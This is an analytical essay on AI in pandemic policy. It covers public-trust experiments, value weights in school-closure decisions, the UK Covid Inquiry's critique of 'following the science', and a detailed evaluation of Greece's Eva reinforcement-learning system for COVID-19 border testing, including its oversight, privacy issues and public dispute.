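Trust in government averaged 3.21 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the text described human officials, and 3.71 when it described AI and its benefits. But the feeling of having lost control rose too, from 4.14 to 4.5. When the text mentioned any of the drawbacks of AI, trust fell below its level with human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43. In those cases, at least 65% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

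Trust may have risen more because of the benefits described than because AI was involved. The study compared an ordinary account of human officials with a favourable account of AI, and one of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". A description of a well-staffed tax office that answers letters in two days might have raised trust just as much. The account of AI's drawbacks was also one-sided, because participants read a paragraph of criticism with no reply from the government.

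Even so, the experiment shows that approval can fall quickly. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which a system works well at first, the government extends it, and people turn against it as they learn what they have given up. In a pandemic, a health authority might gain support with a faster vaccine-booking system, then lose that support when a patient ranked too low finds that nobody can correct the mistake.

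### The promise that a person is still in charge

One answer to that complaint is to promise that a person will review the system's output. Naomi Aoki tested whether this promise affects public trust in an online experiment. The University of Tokyo's *Faculty news* announced the study under the title *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*, which indicates her conclusion.

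The promise of human review may make AI more acceptable, but still less acceptable than a person working alone. Landrum and colleagues describe an experiment by Reis and colleagues that compared medical advice from a physician, an AI chatbot and a physician working with AI. According to König and colleagues, people found the advice less reliable and were less willing to follow it if they had read that AI was involved. A health authority may therefore gain trust by adding human review to an automated system, but lose some by adding AI to its doctors' work.

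People in Wuttke and colleagues' study reacted strongly to the idea that they could not challenge a decision. The study did not test a promise of human review, but this result suggests that promising "an official checks every result" would not address that fear unless residents could reach the official and the official could change the outcome. Wuttke and colleagues also point out that formal oversight can fail because the reviewer has too little time or defers to the machine.

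Assuring people that a person reviews the AI's output could also lead them to trust it more than they should. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the question of whether oversight reduces the risks of AI or merely creates this excess trust. A department whose staff approved each ranking after a ten-second glance could truthfully say that a person was in the loop, and residents would have no way to know that the review was too brief to catch many errors. Laux and colleagues warn of the same problem in European AI policy, which aims to increase trust in AI so that people use it more.

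### What happens after a real decision

None of these studies measured trust in a health authority before and after it disclosed that AI had informed a real decision. They asked about invented plans, labels on short texts or institutions in general. A participant who doesn't mind an algorithm in a survey might feel differently if their parent were moved to the back of a queue because of one.

Research on public opinion of AI in healthcare has mostly covered the technology, not the institutions that use it. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of such research, found that only four studies, about 10%, addressed trust in organisations such as Britain's National Health Service. Studies of the technology alone could show whether people like a tool without showing how its use affects the reputation of the health authority behind it.

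The research on Dominic Cummings's lockdown journey compared England with Scotland and Wales before and after the story broke. A similar study could fill the gap by following residents of several regions through an epidemic and comparing a region that disclosed its use of AI with others that took the same measure without using AI. The comparison regions would be essential because closing schools or rationing a vaccine can change trust whether a person or an AI recommended it.

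Researchers would also have to ask residents whether they knew that AI had been involved. In König's experiment, only about a third of the people who received the note could say a few minutes later that AI had been involved. If as few people noticed a health authority's announcement, the authority's average trust score could stay about the same even if those who noticed lost a great deal of confidence in it.

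## Which parts of a pandemic decision need human judgement?

A recommendation to close schools depends on what will happen with and without the closure, how certain that forecast is, and which outcome is better. The forecast and its certainty are matters of fact, so evidence can show that an official got them wrong. Which outcome is better is a matter of values, and two people who agree on every number can still disagree about it. Someone who objects to a decision that an algorithm recommended may therefore doubt the forecast, or may accept it and dislike the priorities behind the decision.

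### Two hundred deaths and two million school days

Suppose modellers forecast that closing a region's schools for four weeks would avert 200 deaths. The region has 100,000 pupils, and each would miss 20 days, so the cost is 2 million pupil-days. If nothing else matters, closing the schools is the better choice only when

w · D > S

D is the number of deaths averted and S is the number of pupil-days lost. The weight w is the number of pupil-days that someone would give up to avert one death. In this case S/D is 10,000, so closing schools makes sense only to someone who would give up more than 10,000 pupil-days, or about a year of school for 50 children, to avert one death.

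The forecast might be wrong, so it is worth repeating the calculation with 50 and 400 deaths averted, for two officials with different values:

| Deaths averted | Pupil-days lost per death averted | Official with w = 20,000 | Official with w = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40,000 | Keep schools open | Keep schools open |
| 200 | 10,000 | Close them | Keep schools open |
| 400 | 5,000 | Close them | Keep schools open |

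A better forecast could change the decision of the official with the higher weight, but not the other official's decision within this range, and it could not settle their disagreement. Even if the modellers knew that the closure would avert exactly 200 deaths, one official would close the schools and the other would not, and no further data on the epidemic would show that either was mistaken.

Evidence can help people choose the weight w, but it doesn't determine it. A study of how much a lost month of school harms children's later health might change someone's mind about w, but that person must still decide how much the harm matters compared with a death. Using a single weight also hides further choices, such as whether a lost school day counts for more when the child has no computer at home.

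Values can also influence a forecast while it is being made. When data are scarce, modellers have to decide whether they would rather risk an estimate that is too high or one that is too low, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk. The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes legitimate uses of values from illegitimate ones. A modeller can legitimately demand stronger evidence before announcing that a virus is mild, because people could die if she is wrong, but she should not rate the virus as deadlier because she wants schools to close.

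### Believing experts and following them

Believing experts about the facts is not enough reason to follow their recommendation if it contains a value judgement. Bennett (2020), in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, distinguishes "epistemic trust", which is believing what experts say, from "recommendation trust", which is believing that one should do what they recommend. He argues that recommendation trust is harder to justify.

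His argument starts from a principle that the philosopher John Hardwig proposed for factual beliefs. If I have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something, then I have good reasons to believe it too. A patient can therefore reasonably accept a competent, honest doctor's statement that resuscitation outside hospital has a 20% chance of saving a life.

The same principle fails for recommendations. Suppose the doctor has seen many people suffer when resuscitation fails, and so advises the patient to sign a form declining it. That may be a good reason for the doctor to give the advice, but a patient who believes in preserving life in all circumstances does not share that reason. Bennett concludes that the patient also needs good reason to think the recommendation serves the patient's own interests, which can include interests the patient has not recognised. Similarly,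 a resident whose weight is 3,000 pupil-days can believe the forecast of 200 deaths without yet having a reason to support the closure.

An authority cannot earn public confidence through openness alone. If it published every value behind its advice, residents might still disagree with those values. Often it could not publish them all, because they are buried in technical choices that the experts themselves may not have noticed. Bennett thinks people could instead gain confidence from a procedure that takes account of their interests. When there is no time for one, he favours policies that people with different outlooks can each support, and spokespeople whose values the audience shares. He adds that the policy must actually serve those people, since the same techniques could mislead them.

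Bennett's condition about interests applies better to a patient than to a population. A healthy 20-year-old who stays at home mostly protects other people, and any order of priority for a scarce vaccine will leave some people worse off. Whether those people accept the decision is a question of legitimacy, as it was in the German vaccine experiment. Still, Bennett's distinction could help explain why, in the 177-country study, trust in government was associated with fewer infections but trust in science was not.

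### A value choice inside a technical result

An algorithm that recommends a policy has to weigh deaths against other losses, so somebody has to set the weights. Leaving an outcome out gives it a weight of zero. The designers of Austin's alert system wrote down the factor of ten they used to weight its stages, but an AI system that learns from past decisions may absorb the weights of the officials who made them without anyone writing a number down. An official who reviews its output might check the forecast carefully and never notice that the recommendation also depends on those weights.

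This can happen even when the experts are careful and use no AI. In *Report 9*, published on 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the spread of COVID-19 through the households, schools and workplaces of Great Britain and the United States. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely.

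The Imperial College team then compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The best mitigation package would halve deaths, but demand for intensive care would still peak at eight times capacity. Suppression would push the number of people each case infects below one, and might have to continue until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more.

In the published report, the team wrote that they did "not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy". In the version that went to the government's advisers, *Impact of NPIs to reduce Mortality and Healthcare Demand*, the same sentence excluded only the ethical implications. Yet in the published summary the team called suppression "the preferred policy option" for countries able to achieve it. Preferring suppression requires a judgement that the deaths it would avert outweigh its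 costs. The team had estimated deaths and demand for hospital care, but not lost schooling or jobs.

They warned of "enormous social and economic costs" and said there was no easy decision. With hundreds of thousands of lives at stake, most people would probably have preferred the same option under a wide range of weights. Weights matter more when the choice is closer, such as whether to close restaurants an hour earlier, but the public is then less likely to hear about them.

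### "Following the science"

UK ministers then presented their own choices as the work of scientists. Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, they used a version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, concluded that the phrase blurred the boundary between advice and policy, obscured ministers' responsibility and suggested that there was a single scientific view. She thought it might have contributed to the abuse of scientists. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, needed close police protection for nine months.

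Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase, telling the Inquiry that scientists had offered advice and politicians had taken the decisions. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, thought ministers had probably meant to show that they were listening. But the public continued to hear the slogan for weeks after 28 February, the date from which Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told the Inquiry he had seen its limits, because many decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve.

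In August 2020 the UK government ran Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme to support restaurants and other hospitality venues. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had devised it "in the absence of any scientific advice", according to the BBC (2025). Ministers could have decided openly that helping restaurants was worth some extra infections. To defend that choice, they would have needed an estimate of those infections and a willingness to say that they had accepted them.

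Scientists can also be wrong about the facts. According to the BBC, Vallance said he and his colleagues had been "wrong" to think, until mid-March 2020, that they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. If ministers say only that they followed the science, voters cannot tell whether a bad result came from a poor forecast or a poor choice.

The confusion affected the modellers too. Ministers had not told them clearly what the government wanted to achieve or what it would refuse to do, so the modellers had to guess at the politicians' values before deciding what to simulate. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable.

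Officials also received too little information about how certain the scientific advice was. The minutes of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the UK government's main source of scientific advice in a crisis, gave a consensus view but only occasionally a level of confidence. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse objected that a single view gives policymakers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which expert to believe. Hallett judged that consensus had worked well on balance. She recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is and explain the main uncertainties, and that advisers offer a range of options. Experts could then describe the consequences of each and leave the choice to ministers.

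Ministers often mistook scenarios for forecasts. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to argue publicly for a second lockdown. When the worst case did not happen, politicians and newspapers attacked the modellers.

### The missing half of the comparison

The school example has estimates for both sides of the comparison. But for much of 2020, UK ministers had detailed estimates of infections and deaths and little analysis of the harm restrictions would cause. The Treasury modelled some effects of individual measures, such as how school closures would affect parents' work. It didn't estimate how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

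In September 2020, ministers considered a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing for the chancellor called its economic effects "catastrophic" and advised him to oppose it, but contained no analysis of the economic damage if infections kept rising. The next month Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said that too many things were unknown, including how people would behave, to make reliable predictions. That uncertainty justified a wide range of estimates, but not leaving out the economic damage from rising infections. Scotland at least had a common framework from April 2020 that considered economic and social harms alongside the harm from the virus.

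Hallett recommended trying to build a single model that combines epidemiology, economics and health. Lombardelli thought such a model would be unworkable, though other witnesses said it was possible. The model could supply the missing numbers, but if it also gave each policy one total score, its designers would have to decide how many lost jobs or school days count as much as one death. A table with separate columns for deaths, jobs and school days would leave that decision to ministers.

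The Inquiry then made a similar mistake. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation identified two problems with this wording. It overstated how certain the result was, and it risked misdescribing the scenario, because the model had moved both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

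In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted on behalf of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report used more cautious language, and that the finding about a late lockdown rested on all the evidence. The Inquiry tightened its checks on statistics and noted the exchange in its list of publications, *Inquiry Module Reports*. The Inquiry had years to work and still lost the uncertainty when it shortened its report. An AI system that condenses hundreds of pages in seconds for a minister could make the same mistake.

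### The case for calculation

Human judgement was often poor in 2020. In June, Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". If a person's risk of dying rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it has doubled in relative terms but risen by only 1 in 10,000 in absolute terms. An official who confuses the two cannot apply even their own values properly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of the UK government and a Cabinet that often had little part in decisions. In Northern Ireland, a politically divided executive chose a four-week circuit breaker after hearing that it needed to last six weeks.

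People are also inconsistent, and a simple calculation can expose this. An official might refuse a closure in October that would have averted 400 deaths, then order one in January that averts 50, when each closure means 2 million lost pupil-days. Closing in October instead would have saved 350 more lives for the same loss of schooling. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as new evidence that children learn more at home than expected. If there isn't, a program that calculated how heavily each decision weighed deaths against lost schooling would have revealed the inconsistency before January.

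AI systems might also help outsiders see such choices. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that governments need expertise to handle complex problems, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to oversee. He thinks AI could ease this conflict by translating technical material and finding the assumptions and trade-offs a conclusion depends on. For example, a language model could go through the Imperial paper and point out that it counts intensive-care beds but not lost schooling.

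This is a proposal for American law, and Caputo does not test whether people oversee agencies better with such help. An AI system that picks out the assumptions "that matter" is also judging what matters. If a program shows a default weight of 10,000, a tired minister may leave it unchanged. But the argument for making values explicit is strong, because a minister who closes schools without stating a weight has still put some value on the deaths averted.

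### What explicit values require

Officials would have to state their aims before the modelling starts, including any outcome they will not accept. They would also have to choose how much weight each outcome gets and publish those weights under their own names. Many will not want to do this. The officials who oversaw Greece's border testing in 2020, for example, refused to assign a value to an infection. A less demanding method is to calculate the weight at which the decision would change. An official who cannot say exactly how many pupil-days of schooling it is worth losing to prevent a death may still be able to say publicly whether it is more than 10,000.

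They would also have to keep records. Caputo proposes a dossier for each AI system that describes its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. He also wants a new legal process whenever an update effectively changes the rule that the system applies. Under that principle, doubling the weight that a closure model gives to deaths would count as a change of policy, even if the edit to the code were small.

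The public would have to tolerate politicians who admit that they are trading deaths against other harms. That would be difficult, because opponents can easily make such an admission sound callous. People might accept it more readily if residents had helped decide how much weight to give each harm. In deliberative polling, a representative sample of people question experts and discuss a policy before reaching a view. Bennett considers this too slow for an emergency, but a health authority could do it between epidemics. Participants might choose different weights once people they knew were dying, so officials would need a way to revise them.

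All of this depends on people being able to see the advice. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice during a major emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) said the government would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but made no specific promise about economic advice. It warned that sharing advice could sometimes cause harm, and said the government of the day should weigh that risk against factors including "public opinion". If ministers are allowed to withhold advice because of how people might react, the public might not see the trade-offs in the decisions it disputes most.

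## How did officials oversee the algorithm that ran Greece's border testing?

When Greece reopened its borders to tourists on 1 July 2020, it could test only a fraction of arrivals for COVID-19. The tests needed specialised laboratory machines, and new ones took three to six months to obtain. The national committee of experts had planned to test 10% to 15% of arrivals at random. Instead, from 6 August until the end of October, an AI system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 of the country's entry points.

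The project began at the end of April, when Kimon Drakopoulos, a data scientist at the University of Southern California, emailed the prime minister to offer his team's help. After a half-hour conversation, the prime minister passed Drakopoulos's details to the government's epidemiologists. The Greek civil protection ministry's *Νίκος Χαρδαλιάς στη Βουλή προς την αντιπολίτευση για τον Αλγόριθμο EΥA* (2020) gives this account, and adds that nobody else submitted a proposal and that the team worked for free.

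Most of the officials who would rely on Eva had no technical training. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain that needing to win these officials' confidence shaped many, if not all, of their design choices. Above all, they wanted an epidemiologist to be able to follow and challenge the calculations.

### From a traveller's form to a test

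Eva used reinforcement learning, a type of AI in which a program learns from the results of its own earlier choices. Each day's testing went through five steps:

1. At least 24 hours before arrival, one member of each household filled in an online form. It asked for their country and region of origin, age group, gender, point and date of entry, and destination in Greece.
2. Eva sorted the travellers into groups, mostly by country.
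3. It estimated the prevalence in each group (the share of travellers who were infected) from the past two weeks of test results.
4. Just after midnight, it divided the day's tests among the groups and entry points and picked people at random within each group. Every traveller received a code, which border staff scanned on arrival.
5. Travellers who took a test isolated while a laboratory processed it. The results came back within 24 to 48 hours and went into the next estimates.

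Each day in August and September, Eva processed forms from about 41,830 households, and staff carried out about 5,400 tests. Allowing for people who filled in a form but never came, staff tested about one arriving household in six. Eva's computing cost only $17 to $25 a day, but the testing operation needed 32 laboratories and about 400 health workers.

The details on the forms could have split travellers into more than 500,000 groups, most of them with hardly any people. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that Eva kept the number down by using a statistical method called LASSO once a week to find details that predicted infection better than country alone. If travellers from Madrid had tested positive unusually often, for example, Eva would have split Spain into "Madrid" and "not Madrid". The method picked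 out a handful of regions but never an age group or a gender, which the designers think is because one person filled in the form for a whole family.

### Estimating prevalence from a few cases

Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so the share of a group's tests that were positive was a very unreliable estimate of prevalence for small groups. Averaged across countries, the estimate's typical error was at least 1.8 percentage points, about nine times the typical prevalence, so assuming that nobody was infected would have been more accurate.

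Eva combined each group's results with the average for all groups:

estimate = [S/(S + n)] · average prevalence + [n/(S + n)] · observed rate

Here n is the number of people tested in the group, and S is the weight given to the average. Statisticians call this an empirical Bayes estimate, because the program calculates both S and the average from the data. Eva calculated them separately for countries under different travel restrictions.

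Suppose S is 200 and the average prevalence is 0.2%. If one of 50 travellers from a small country tests positive, the estimate is

(200/250) · 0.2% + (50/250) · 2% = 0.56%

If 40 of 2,000 travellers from a large country test positive, it is

(200/2,200) · 0.2% + (2,000/2,200) · 2% = 1.84%

The observed rate is 2% in both countries, but one case in 50 could easily be due to chance. The formula has the same effect as adding 200 imaginary travellers of average risk to each group's results, and an official could check it with a pocket calculator.

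The estimates also came with a range. In this example, the 90% range is roughly 0.1% to 1.5% for the small country and 1.4% to 2.3% for the large one. Greek officials typically began to discuss restrictions on a country when its estimated prevalence passed 0.5%. A single positive test would have put the small country over that threshold, and an official who saw only "0.56%" might have restricted it. Because the range includes values well below and well above 0.5%, the better response would be to test more of its travellers.

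### Why Eva tested travellers who looked safe

Eva allocated some tests to groups whose risk was uncertain. If it had tested only the groups with the highest estimates, within a few days it would have had no recent results for groups with mid-range estimates. An outbreak in one of their home countries could have gone unnoticed at the Greek border. Researchers call this a trade-off between exploitation (using tests where they will probably find infections now) and exploration (using tests to learn where infections will be later).

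The designers tuned Eva to give every group with enough travellers at least 500 tests every two weeks, which they considered roughly enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. The distinction is still rough, because 500 tests would find two or three cases on average at 0.5% and usually one or none at 0.1%.

From late August, about 40% of tests went to people who would not have been tested under a policy of testing only those with the highest estimated risk. Many of them came from groups with a middling risk, so the average estimated prevalence among the people Eva selected was only about 20% lower than under that policy.

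Some officials at first thought these tests were wasteful. The designers responded with a chart on the officials' dashboard that ranked the groups from highest to lowest estimated prevalence and showed the range around each estimate. This gave officials a reason to test a group with a low estimate and a very wide range, since it might be much riskier than it looked. A second chart showed how many travellers from each group Eva would test and how many it would let through.

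The delay in laboratory results nearly made the exploration tests impossible to defend. Eva had to assign thousands of tests before it learned the results of the previous day's. A standard program would keep sending tests to an uncertain group, because nothing would reduce the uncertainty until the results arrived. Eva therefore updated its records each time it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already come back. If a group's record contained a positives and b negatives, and its estimated prevalence was r, the update was

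a → a + r and b → b + (1 − r)

This leaves the estimate unchanged but narrows the range, so the program moves on to other groups sooner.

Bastani and colleagues calculated that if this step had been skipped on 1 September, Eva would have tested more than half of the arrivals from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000 travellers, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. An epidemiologist would have been right to object to that allocation. With the step, Eva tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

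### One extra case in a black box

A more sophisticated method might have found patterns that Eva's formula missed, but it would have been much harder for officials to question. The designers tested one such method, gradient boosting, a widely used technique that combines many small decision trees. It is a "black box", meaning people can't easily trace how it reaches a result.

They trained the algorithm on 67,154 records from the two weeks before 1 September, then added one invented traveller from country A who had tested positive, and trained it again. Estimates for other countries changed by anything from a fall of 81% to a rise of 504%, when they should hardly have changed at all. The estimate that fell by 81% had started above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss restrictions. An official who relaxed the rules for that country because of the fall would have been responding to a single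 case from another country.

With Eva's formula, an extra case from country A raises that country's estimate and affects other countries' estimates only slightly, through the average and its weight. Bastani and colleagues prove that when the number of groups is extremely large, an extra case never lowers any country's estimate. For the roughly 170 countries in their data, this is a good approximation but isn't guaranteed.

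The experiment is a strong argument against using that particular black box to set travel rules, but it covers only one method and one date. It also compares the two methods' stability, not their accuracy. A stable estimate can still be wrong, and a formula that officials understand could give them too much confidence in poor data. The simple formula did let officials investigate an estimate that looked odd. They could check how many people from that country had taken a test, how many were positive and what the average was, then compare those figures with other evidence.

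Eva did not meet this standard at first. According to the civil protection ministry, until Eva had enough results from the border, the team divided tests in proportion to risk scores from a neural network. The network used each country's published figures on cases, deaths and testing. Neural networks are usually at least as hard to interpret as gradient boosting, so officials probably had less opportunity to question the scores during that phase.

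### Which decisions people kept

Nobody approved the nightly list of travellers to test, although the designers call their approach "human-in-the-loop analytics". The program had less than five minutes to produce the list and send out the codes. For individual tests, this was the loosest form of human oversight, much like the Texas 15% rule. Border agents could test someone on their own initiative, but did so for only 0.6% of arrivals.

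Epidemiologists controlled the system as a whole more tightly. The ministry says they reviewed the method daily in May and June, and that the system was approved on 15 June on condition that they keep monitoring its estimates and results. The designers also met twice a week with a committee of scientists and policymakers. If Eva did worse than random testing, the government could return to random testing within a day. This fallback made the oversight meaningful, because officials who lost confidence in Eva could stop using it without closing the border.

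People also set the limits Eva worked within. The General Secretariat of Public Health decided how many tests each entry point would get. The committee of experts allowed laboratories to test samples in pools of five, but rejected larger pools and rapid tests because it doubted their accuracy.

Officials themselves made the most consequential decision, whether to "grey-list" a country. Travellers from a grey-listed country had to show a negative test before arriving. Eva's estimates identified candidates, the COVID-19 taskforce discussed them with the designers, and the prime minister's office reviewed and authorised the decisions. Greece grey-listed ten countries in this way, including Spain, Belgium and Sweden. The designers estimated that grey-listing reduced arrivals from a country by 39% after a week and COVID-19 prevalence among those who still came by 44%.

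In theory, the team could have calculated an ideal cut-off for grey-listing from the harm of an imported infection and the value of a tourist's visit, but officials preferred to keep some flexibility to consider other factors. This division of work was sensible because an unnecessary grey-listing could disrupt thousands of trips and cause a diplomatic dispute, whereas a traveller whom Eva selected unnecessarily lost a day or two of holiday. However, because of this flexibility, members of the public who know a country's estimated prevalence still can't tell whether officials restricted it for medical or political reasons.

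The same reluctance to put a price on infections came up when the team decided which laboratories would serve which entry points. More routes between them would allow staff to find slightly more infections, but would cost more in transport. Some entry points might also need two types of swab, which complicated the work. The team's program searched for the plan with the highest value of

infections found − β · (number of routes) − γ · (entry points with both swab types)

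Choosing β requires deciding how many infections it is worth missing to save the cost of one route, which officials were unwilling or unable to do. The designers therefore built a tool that let officials try different values of β and see the resulting plans. In one set of results, the plans ranged from 31 to 43 routes, and the extra routes increased the expected number of infections found only slightly. Officials could use what they knew about the islands and laboratories to pick a plan that looked reasonable.

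Choosing the cheaper plan still meant accepting a few missed infections, but officials made that choice themselves, knowing the consequences.

### How many more infections did Eva find?

To judge Eva's performance, the designers had to estimate how many infections other methods of choosing travellers would have found with the same number of tests. They used inverse propensity weighting. For each group of travellers, they multiplied the number of infections Eva found by the share of the group the other method would have tested, then divided by the share Eva tested.

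Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from a risky country and 9,000 from a safer one, and there are 2,000 tests. Eva assigns 800 tests to the first group (80% of travellers), which reveal 16 infections, and 1,200 to the second (13.3%), which reveal two. Random testing would cover 20% of each group, so it would find about four infections in the first (16 × 20/80) and three in the second (2 × 20/13.3), or seven in total, compared with Eva's 18. This estimate works because Eva picks people at random within each group, so the travellers it selects should resemble those it doesn't.

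Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with random testing and with three rules based on each country's published statistics. The table shows how many infections each rule would have found as a share of those Eva found, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Rule for choosing travellers | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 73.4% (±11.0) |
| Cases per head in the home country | 69.0% (±9.4) | 91.5% (±11.7) |
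| Deaths per head in the home country | 72.7% (±10.6) | 88.8% (±10.5) |
| Share of the home country's tests that were positive | 79.7% (±9.3) | 87.1% (±10.4) |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the rules based on public statistics. The advantage shrank in October, when fewer tourists came and staff could test a larger share of them. By then, the differences between Eva and the rules based on public statistics were small enough to be due to chance.

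Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta acknowledge in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that random testing is a weak standard of comparison. Public statistics are a fairer one, and Eva's designers made two choices that favoured them. They used figures that others had later cleaned up, although the originals contained gaps and even negative numbers of deaths. They also assumed that Greece would have grey-listed the same countries at the same time without Eva.

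Eva's designers suggest public statistics did badly because tourists differ from the general population of their home country. German visitors to Greece, for example, were younger than Germans in general. The statistics also lagged behind infections among travellers, often by about nine days. When the designers tried to predict from public data which countries had a prevalence above 0.5%, most of their models did barely better than guessing. But they used Eva's estimates as the correct answers, so errors in those estimates would have made the public data look less useful than they were.

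The ratios also give little indication of how many people were involved, because the designers withheld the actual counts for privacy. If one or two tests in every 1,000 were positive, 5,400 daily tests would have found roughly 5 to 11 infected travellers, and random testing roughly 3 to 6. Finding those few extra people each day was worthwhile because each could have started an outbreak on an island. But nobody can infer from this difference how many infections Eva prevented within Greece.

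The evaluation was not independent. Drakopoulos was an unpaid adviser to the government, and the five epidemiologists the ministry names as Eva's assessors are all co-authors of the study. The team declared these interests and published its code and a simplified version of the data. The method of comparison is also standard and leaves limited room for choices that favour the desired result. The finding that Eva beat random testing in the peak season is therefore credible. The claim that officials supervised it well has weaker support, because it comes from the people who built the system and the people who supervised it. The study does not report how often officials rejected an estimate, so it can't show whether automation bias affected them.

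### Privacy and secrecy

Travellers had to fill in the form to enter Greece, so they had little choice about giving their data. In a briefing for the European Parliament, *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread*, Kritikos (2020) questioned whether people could give informed consent to a mandatory form. He also warned that errors could stigmatise people, and called for an assessment of the algorithm's impact and for thorough validation to earn public trust. The designers reply that the law allowed the government to process the data for a task in the public interest, a separate legal basis from consent.

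They also limited what the form asked. It left out travellers' occupations, for example, which might have improved the predictions but would have been intrusive to ask about. The government kept the personal data, and the designers had no access to it. The designers admit that removing names does not make people anonymous. If only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese region of Gozo on a given day, anyone with the airline's passenger list could work out her test result.

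Chelioudakis (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reports that under the privacy policy, travellers' data was to be destroyed 23 days after they entered the country. But he found that the official website did not make clear how a traveller's country of residence and recent trips affected the risk assessment, so a tourist sent for a test could not have learned there why Eva had picked them. Officials, by contrast, had a dashboard that ranked every group of travellers.

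The government set out its rules for the travel form in a ministerial decision in June 2020. But for permits to leave home during lockdown, the General Secretariat for Civil Protection, which was also responsible for the travel form data, only posted a data protection policy online. According to *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Stress Test on the Right to Protection*, it did so without prior scrutiny or consultation. In *Automating COVID responses*, Appelman, van Brakel and colleagues (2021) found similar problems in many countries, where governments too often adopted automated systems with almost no transparency or evidence that they worked. They count efficient testing strategies among the more promising uses of such systems.

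Selecting people by where they come from can also be discriminatory. Hamsa Bastani, one of the designers, told WBUR's *Smarter health* that an algorithm could reduce bias because it compares its predictions with test results. Eva's exploration tests support her argument, because they kept checking groups that looked safe. A border guard who stops people from only one country will find infections only among them. Even so, a healthy traveller from a high-risk country was more likely to start a holiday in isolation because of other people's test results.

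### Ten questions after the second lockdown

Greece went back into lockdown on 7 November 2020. Two days later, the Union of Informaticians of Greece, an association of computing professionals, put ten questions to the government in *SARS-CoV-2* (2020). Eight were about Eva. The union wanted to know where the government had published the algorithm, who had reviewed it, how well it worked and what its error rates were.

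Drakopoulos replied the next day that the team had volunteered, that there had been no competition for the work, and that the scientific papers would be ready in December. The union published his reply in a second statement, also titled *SARS-CoV-2* (2020), and said it had heard nothing from the ministries. It objected that the government had relied on Eva all summer before any full description existed, so nobody could have assessed how well Eva was likely to work.

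That goes too far if the ministry is right that its epidemiologists had reviewed the method every day for two months. But those epidemiologists were advising the government that used it. Independent experts had no paper or code to examine until the tourist season was over, too late for their criticism to change how Greece tested anyone.

The two sides also argued about error rates. Drakopoulos said the question was "not well posed" because the answer depended on how many people arrived and how many tests were available. He had a point, since Eva ranked groups and did not declare any individual infected or safe. But the union was asking how many infected travellers got through, which the public had good reason to care about. The published results allow a rough estimate. Staff tested about 18% of arrivals in the peak season, so random testing would have caught about 18% of infected travellers.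 Eva caught 1.85 times as many, or about a third. Roughly two in three infected travellers therefore entered without a positive test, even though the system worked as its designers intended.

The union also blamed the second wave on the decision to open the borders. The designers' evaluation cannot settle that claim, because it compares ways of testing at an open border. Opening the border was a political choice, and a good testing algorithm could have made that choice look safer than it was.

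In December, two opposition members of parliament questioned Nikos Hardalias, the deputy minister for civil protection. One asked whether Eva was the reason Greece tested too few people, and the other had called the algorithm "criminal". Hardalias explained what each body had done, submitted the designers' CVs and pointed out that the code was now public. He also said that health officials, not Eva, had set the number of tests. These were useful answers, but the title of his ministry's press release accused the opposition of calling whatever they didn't understand magic and wanting to burn it at the stake. That would have done little to reassure people with honest doubts about the system.

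Bastani told WBUR that the name Eva was supposed to "inspire trust or confidence amongst the population". The designers' evidence of trust is that government ministries used Eva's estimates to position mobile testing teams, direct contact tracing and adjust distancing rules. They report no survey of travellers or Greek residents.

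## What went wrong when formulas ranked people for vaccines and shielding?

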